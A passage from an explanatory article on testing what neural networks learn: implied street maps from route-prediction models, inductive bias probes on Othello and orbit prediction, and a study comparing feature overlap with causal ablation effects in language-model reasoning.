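| Shortest, altered distances | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

The last column shows the results when a random legal turn replaced the model's choice 10% of the time. Without these detours, all three models gave valid routes at least 96% of the time. For the model trained on shortest routes, replacing 1% of turns cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

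Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to correct routes. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

An incoherent map doesn't always make a model fragile. The random-walk model produced the impossible map but still gave valid routes 74% of the time when three quarters of its turns were replaced. The other models had seen only efficient routes, so they may have failed on detours partly because they had no practice in recovering from a wrong turn. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) changed the test pairs to avoid penalizing models for poor long-range planning, and got substantially better results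 from deeper networks. Testers need to report both compression and distinction precision. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training a model to predict several turns at once improved the first but slightly lowered the second.

### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Another way to study what a network has learned is to see how it generalizes from a small amount of new data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call their version an inductive bias probe, though it examines behavior after further training, not activations. It works as follows:

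1. Choose a world model, such as the rules of a board game, that assigns each input to a state.
2. Create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Train a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' predictions for new inputs.

If the network generalizes by state, two inputs in the same state should get the same prediction, and inputs in different states should often get different ones. R-IB (respecting state) measures the first property, and D-IB (distinguishing state) measures the second. A network that always gives the same prediction scores perfectly on R-IB but fails on D-IB.

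A transformer trained on the board game Othello predicted legal moves about 90% of the time. Its R-IB was 0.70, compared with 0.71 for a transformer that had never seen the game, and its D-IB was 0.62, compared with 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not made it generalize by board position. Further tests suggested that the models tended to group together different boards that had the same legal next moves. A model can predict a legal move without distinguishing between such boards.

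The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions in orbit. Its predictions of future positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. But when they trained it further on small datasets, it did not generalize according to the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. They also trained it to predict gravitational force, then searched for a formula that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the squared distance. The search instead found a different nonsensical formula, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

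That comparison is somewhat unfair because a planet's path barely depends on its own mass, so the transformer may have had little information from which to infer a mass that the comparison system was given. This explains less well its poor force predictions in our own solar system, where its further training included 1% of the true forces. The experiment is good evidence that accurate orbit prediction does not require Newton's law, but it does not rule out a more limited model, such as the geometric rules Kepler used to predict orbits before Newton.

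### Shared concepts and their effect on the answer

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) directly compares correlational and causal measures inside language models. It tests whether a model's written reasoning involves the same internal concepts as the answer it gives without reasoning, using five open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions.

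The researchers identified concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They recorded which features were active when the model answered directly and which were active when it answered after writing out its reasoning. They then measured the overlap between the two sets with three correlational metrics. One of these, Jaccard similarity, is the number of features active in both cases divided by the number active in either.

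The causal metric, Δp, measures what happens when the researchers remove the shared features from the direct run:

Δp = P(answer, activations intact) − P(answer, shared features removed).

For example, if the answer's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, Δp is 0.60. If it stays at 0.90, Δp is zero, no matter how much the two sets of features overlap.

The overlap was generally high, but it correlated only weakly with Δp. Average correlations were mostly between 0 and 0.2, and some in early layers were negative. Among cases with above-median overlap on the strongest of the three metrics, 54% had an above-median Δp, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlations may have been weak partly because overlap was high everywhere and so varied little.

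Removing the same number of randomly chosen features that were active in only one of the two runs had almost no effect, so Δp reflects more than the general damage from removing features. But removing the most strongly active features had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones, so the shared features may matter mainly because they are strongly active. A high Δp shows that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the reasoning, but it does not show that the written steps produced the answer.

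Overlap is useful for choosing what to test, and Δp starts from a list of shared features. But Wang and colleagues are right that overlap cannot replace the intervention when the claim is about what drives an answer. A claim that a hospital's model uses severity also needs an intervention. A probe can suggest where to look. The tester should then replace the severity in a severe, treated patient's run with that from a mild case, and check that the predicted recovery rate rises from 50% to 90%. This should also hold for patients not used to find the alignment. If the same method can also make the prediction depend on how many bookshelves the patient owns, the alignment is probably too flexible to trust.
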